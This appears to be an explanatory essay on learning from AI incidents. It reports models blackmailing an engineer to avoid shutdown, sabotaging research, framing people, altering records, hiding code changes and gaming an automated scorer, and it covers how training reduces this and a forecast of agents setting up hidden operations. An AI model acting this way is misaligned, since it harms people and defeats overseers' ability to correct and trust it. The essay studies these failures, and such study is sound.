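Changing how a model behaves is harder than isolating it, partly because a fix can work only on the case that prompted it. In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in fictional dilemmas, some of which gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

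In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train this behaviour out of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, which gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They first tried training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI made the right choice. They then produced better examples, in which the AI also discussed its values, and finally used more of them. Another set contained ordinary conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. The table shows the amount of training text in tokens and the average rate of misbehaviour.

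| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with discussion of values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on this test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits for other kinds of misbehaviour, and training on advice improved those results while training on similar dilemmas didn't. If a company had trained on similar dilemmas and looked only at the original test, it would no longer have seen a warning sign, even though most of the problem remained.

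Something similar happened with released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, the model misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained more broadly. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

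Broader training without such dilemmas also worked. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model reasons as well as correct behaviour. They produced the advice by having Claude rewrite each answer to fit those principles more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. This is strong evidence that the quality of the answers mattered, though the rewriting may have improved other things besides the reasons.

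Models can also learn different lessons from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. The examples alone did not determine which rule the models learned, just as the five invented test runs fitted four rules.

The broader training's success also has limits. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and kept those that did best on the dilemmas, so some of the improvement on that test may be luck. The audits guard against this, but they cover a limited range of situations. Anthropic had used the new methods on every model released since Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company. After the blackmail problem was largely gone, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog found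 four other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents altering records and hiding changes to code.

Anthropic's response to the summer's incidents carries the same risk. It has added a security exercise with no permitted solution to its standard tests, and it is training models on more tasks that are impossible by design. Both steps are reasonable, but as the training becomes more like the test, a good score will become weaker evidence of how the models behave in other situations.

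### Two scandals with opposite lessons

People also over-correct after single cases. Astral Codex Ten listed the advice that effective altruists received after FTX collapsed and after the OpenAI board dispute, and the full list contains four contradictions.

| After FTX | After the OpenAI board dispute |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without proof | Never accuse a chief executive without proof |
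| Companies need strong boards | Overly strong boards are dangerous |
| Say nothing until a good lawyer approves | Get your side of the story out at once |
| Do what is right and stop calculating | Play corporate politics or you will lose |

Scott Alexander accepts that the movement made mistakes both times, but he argues that anyone who reacts as strongly as possible to each failure will swing from one mistake to the opposite one.

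A single scandal usually shows the harm from only one kind of error. FTX showed what can happen when people accuse a chief executive too late, and the OpenAI dispute showed what can happen when they do it too early. To decide how much proof to require before making an accusation, people would need to know how often each error happens and how much damage it does. A rule could fit both cases, for example by requiring proof only when a company has a board, but it would be untested because it was written to fit those two cases.

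AI developers face a similar trade-off. A model that never gives up may break into a stranger's system, while one that gives up easily isn't useful. Anthropic left impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, but it has since changed its mind about that decision. After further experiments, it no longer believes these tasks were a major cause of the laziness, which is a better reason for changing course than the incident alone.

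### Using the moment

The best argument for acting strongly on one event is that the event can help companies coordinate, even if it proves little. Suppose five AI companies would each accept a month's delay to make their tests safer, but only if at least three of the others did the same. All five might privately want the delay, but none would act without expecting enough of the others to join. A dramatic incident could create that expectation, which could be enough for all five to go ahead, even if their estimates of the risk barely changed.

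Alexander uses this argument to explain the campaign against sexual abuse that followed the revelations about Harvey Weinstein. Hollywood insiders learned little new from the scandal, but because of it, everyone who wanted to act could be confident that others would join in. Alexander therefore thinks activists should use dramatic events.

Something like this may have begun in 2026, when Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a common set of precautions. Anthropic also reported that the incidents had increased discussion of slowing down AI development, and that many of its employees had signed a letter calling for coordination. Cotra wants to go further, with uniformly enforced minimum standards for every company.

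Cotra adds that the next warning may be harder to see. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Future agents might hide better, and a company might play down what it found.

If she is right, a quiet year will be less reassuring than it used to be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that agents at a company are doing something dangerous, and an 80% chance that this would come to light within a year if they were. A year without news should lower the first estimate to 17%. If the chance of discovery were only 20%, the estimate should fall only to 44%. There is less reason to wait for more evidence if that evidence is likely to be less informative.

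A policy made quickly may rest on a wrong account of what happened, and that can do great harm. Alexander argues that the September 11 attacks surprised Americans so much that they began to see terrorists everywhere. The United States then invaded Iraq, in part because it believed that Saddam Hussein was planning terrorist attacks. A law based on the first account of the Hugging Face attack would do less damage than that invasion, but it might require companies to secure test answers that the agents could already calculate. Martin is wary of rushing to legislate after each incident, though he thinks clearer civil liability could help with failures in testing.

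Both sides have a point, and choosing measures carefully can address much of what concerns each. Companies and governments can use the attention after an incident to agree on isolation, live monitoring and proper records, which don't depend on any one explanation of the agents' motives. Rules that only make sense if one explanation is right are less urgent. For those, they could fund a test to settle whether that explanation is right and set a date to reconsider the rules.

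### Writing a lesson down so that it can fail

A lesson like "We need to take alignment more seriously" can't turn out to be false, so nobody can learn from it later. A useful record of a lesson includes a forecast, at least one rival explanation, a test on cases that weren't used to form the lesson, and a review date.

For example, the re-runs in which Anthropic's research model could abandon an impossible task without penalty seem to teach that agents need a way out. A developer could record it like this:

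| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Agents break rules on impossible tasks because they have no acceptable way to stop |
| Rival explanation | Any extra message about the rules makes agents more careful for a while |
| Test | 100 new impossible tasks in accounting and programming, run once with the way out and once with an ordinary reminder of the rules |
| Forecast | Agents with the way out will break the rules less than half as often as agents with the reminder |
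| Second forecast | Agents with the way out will abandon no more than 5% of tasks that can be solved |
| Review date | March 1, 2027, or the release of the next model if that is earlier |

The test includes the reminder because both explanations would predict an improvement if the developer compared the way out with no message at all. The lesson came from computer security, so the tasks come from other fields, and someone who hasn't seen the original incident should write them. The second forecast checks for the opposite error, in which the model gives up too easily.

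A hundred tasks are enough to detect a large effect. If agents break the rules on 30 tasks with the reminder and on 10 with the way out, the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the figures are 30 and 25, the forecast has failed. The developer might still keep the way out, since it takes almost no effort, but should stop citing the lack of one as the explanation for the attack.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a process with several of these elements. They propose a cause, test it by experiment, look for a remedy that also works on a test kept out of training, and then watch a full-scale training run for the expected improvement and for surprises. They don't mention a review date. If developers keep using the same test to choose between remedies, it gradually stops being independent, so they need to replace it from time to time.

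A forecast can have a deadline and still be hard to check. In late August Cotra predicted that leading agents would probably be able, within six months, to set up a hidden operation of their own inside an AI company. That is more specific than most lessons from the summer. But if nobody has found such an operation when the six months end in February 2027, the agents may have been unable to set one up, unwilling to try, or good at hiding it. To check the forecast, a company would have to ask agents to attempt it in a closed copy of its own network and see whether its security staff could find them.
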